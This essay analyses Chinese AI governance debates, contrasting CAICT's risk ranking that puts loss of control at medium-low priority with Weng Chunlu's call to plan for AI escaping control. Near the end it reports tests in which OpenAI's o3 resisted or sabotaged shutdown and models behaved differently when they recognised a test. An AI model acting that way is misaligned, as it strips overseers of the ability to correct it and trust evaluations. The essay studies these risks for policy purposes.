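Yao and colleagues describe a problem that scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. If regulators wait for proof that a model is dangerous, society may already depend on it, but if they act early, they may misjudge the technology and restrict something harmless. The Fudan report proposes firm red lines for risks to human survival and strategic stability, and flexible regulation, closely tied to use, for less sensitive matters. Its examples of intolerable risks include highly autonomous systems going out of control and AI attacks on power grids or financial networks.

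### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

CAICT gives the most developed official-sounding reason for not putting loss of control first. In a November 2025 report, summarised by AI Safety in China, it proposed setting governance priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

| Priority | Type of risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology |
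|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Serious risks that current systems already show | High | High | Already in use |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | For example, uses still at the proof-of-concept stage | – | – | – |

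CAICT called for long-term monitoring of loss of control, and for technical preparation as capabilities advance. The ranking is a defensible way to divide this year's staff and money, since data leaks are hurting people now and regulators know how to reduce them.

The method has two weaknesses. First, maturity and likelihood overlap. Loss of control seems unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so the ranking counts much the same fact twice. Second, some precautions take years to prepare, so a regulator who starts designing tests for loss of control only once it looks likely may not finish in time.

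CAICT's other work also raises doubts about the ranking. In its 2024 risk report, CAICT warned that a low-priority risk can become a high-priority one as circumstances change, and told organisations to review their ratings regularly. In January 2026, two months after the ranking, it wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that the limits of large models' abilities are unclear and change quickly. It listed loss of control among the resulting problems and concluded that neither fixed standards nor later repairs could be relied on to contain them. It also found that companies struggle to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons, which weakens any ranking that depends on likelihood.

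In the January report, CAICT nevertheless keeps its practical focus, welcoming a worldwide shift of attention from large, general risks to the ones that hold back industry. It also advises developers to decide in advance how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's capability thresholds as an example. CAICT therefore seems comfortable with capability thresholds as company policy, though not yet as the basis for a state risk tier.

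### Weng Chunlu's AI "Chernobyl"

In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, by contrast, Weng Chunlu (2025) wants regulators to plan for AI escaping human control as if it were certain to happen, not as a statistically rare event. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, compares the worst AI accident to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

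Weng thinks ordinary risk management looks only at how a danger develops and what damage it does. He would add an earlier stage that examines what is distinctive about AI as the source of the danger, and a final stage that deals with effects on later generations. The phrase "fourth-order avoidance" in the title refers to these four stages.

Weng gives several reasons not to rely on blame after an accident. An AI error often combines small mistakes by the data supplier, the engineers and the user, so courts may not find one responsible party. The designers may have been unable to foresee what the system would do, and the system isn't a legal person. Even a correct verdict can't undo the damage. His example is a trading algorithm that could wipe out a trillion dollars within moments.

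Weng defines a safety threshold as the point in a system's development beyond which people could no longer control its risks. He agrees with critics of thresholds that a fixed threshold won't work, because it will either hold back harmless systems or fail when conditions change. He proposes to keep adjusting it based on the system's internal state, its surroundings, and past incidents. Developers would have to explain each change to outside reviewers and tell users the current safety level.

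He also proposes a list that matches capabilities to risk levels, according to how complex a system's thinking is and how much it can do in the world. This is a capability trigger in the full sense:

- A model that can write code by itself would count as high-risk, and its developer would have to accept an audit every month.
- The maker of a robot that can act physically would pay a deposit in proportion to the most damage the robot could do.
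- Critical systems would carry a physical cut-off that works independently of the software.

The details of Weng's proposal need a lot of work. Nearly every general-purpose model can now write code, so his list would put most of the industry in the high-risk class, which is the kind of over-regulation Xu and Zhang Limei fear. He would also let any region that detects an extreme risk freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide. Governments are unlikely to accept this, and a freeze couldn't reach open-weight models on private computers. He ends by suggesting that a group of people be kept entirely away from AI so that it could never learn how they think, and admits that this may sound like science fiction.

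A deeper problem with treating the worst case as certain is that almost any precaution then looks worthwhile, and regulators lose a way to choose between precautions. A threshold needs at least a rough judgement of likelihood. But Weng's paper shows that a scholar inside a Party institution can argue for capability tiers in the Party's own language of "bottom-line thinking".

Others share Weng's worry. An expert at a leading Chinese national security think tank has warned that humans could lose control of AI, according to AI Safety in China. Yao and colleagues report that many experts at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai wanted developers to deal with safety before release and expected risk to rise disproportionately once models passed certain thresholds. Chinese scholars therefore disagree about much the same things as Western scholars do.

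### The facts in dispute

How soon agents could act alone for long enough to escape control is partly an empirical question. Early in 2026 the International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, found that agents couldn't yet do so but that the time they could work alone was growing rapidly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Yao and colleagues cite a figure from the same report, that the length of software task agents can handle doubles every seven months. At that pace it grows about elevenfold in two years. A judgement that loss of control is unlikely soon could therefore be out of date well before a law based on it is due for revision. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is further evidence that CAICT's ranking should be reconsidered, although people were able to stop and study that incident.

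The case for grading by application is stronger if loss of control would emerge gradually, because regulators could then tighten the rules for each application as problems appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that it will emerge this way, as models gain influence over more decisions. At the institute's most serious level, however, corrective measures no longer work, so gradual change helps only if people notice it and act before that point. The experts at the Shanghai conference expected sudden jumps, which would leave less time. Records of near misses, with dates and causes, would help to show which view is right, and developers currently hold most of them.

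For misuse, the central question is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. The evidence is strongest for hacking. AI Safety in China reports that in CAICT's tests of Chinese coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The figures are from 2025 and cover code, not completed attacks. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and the November report didn't discuss them. Controlled trials comparing novices working with and without a model would be the most useful evidence here.

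The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can measure dangerous behaviour reliably. Two Chinese reports describe tests of whether OpenAI's o3 model would let people shut it down. CAICT reports that o3 resisted in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Yao and colleagues report sabotage in 79% of runs without such an instruction. Regulators who grade by application can point out that this one instruction seems to have changed the result greatly. But o3 was able to disable the shutdown mechanism in both cases, and a capability trigger depends on what a model can do, not how often it does it. CAICT also reports that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which remains the more serious difficulty.

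Finally, the value of a threshold depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. With a gap of about four months, strict controls on closed models would delay attackers only briefly unless the controls also covered open releases. Defenders of grading by use might conclude that thresholds are futile and that money is better spent on repairing vulnerable software. But a four-month delay also gives time for those repairs, and a pre-release threshold for open models could lengthen it.
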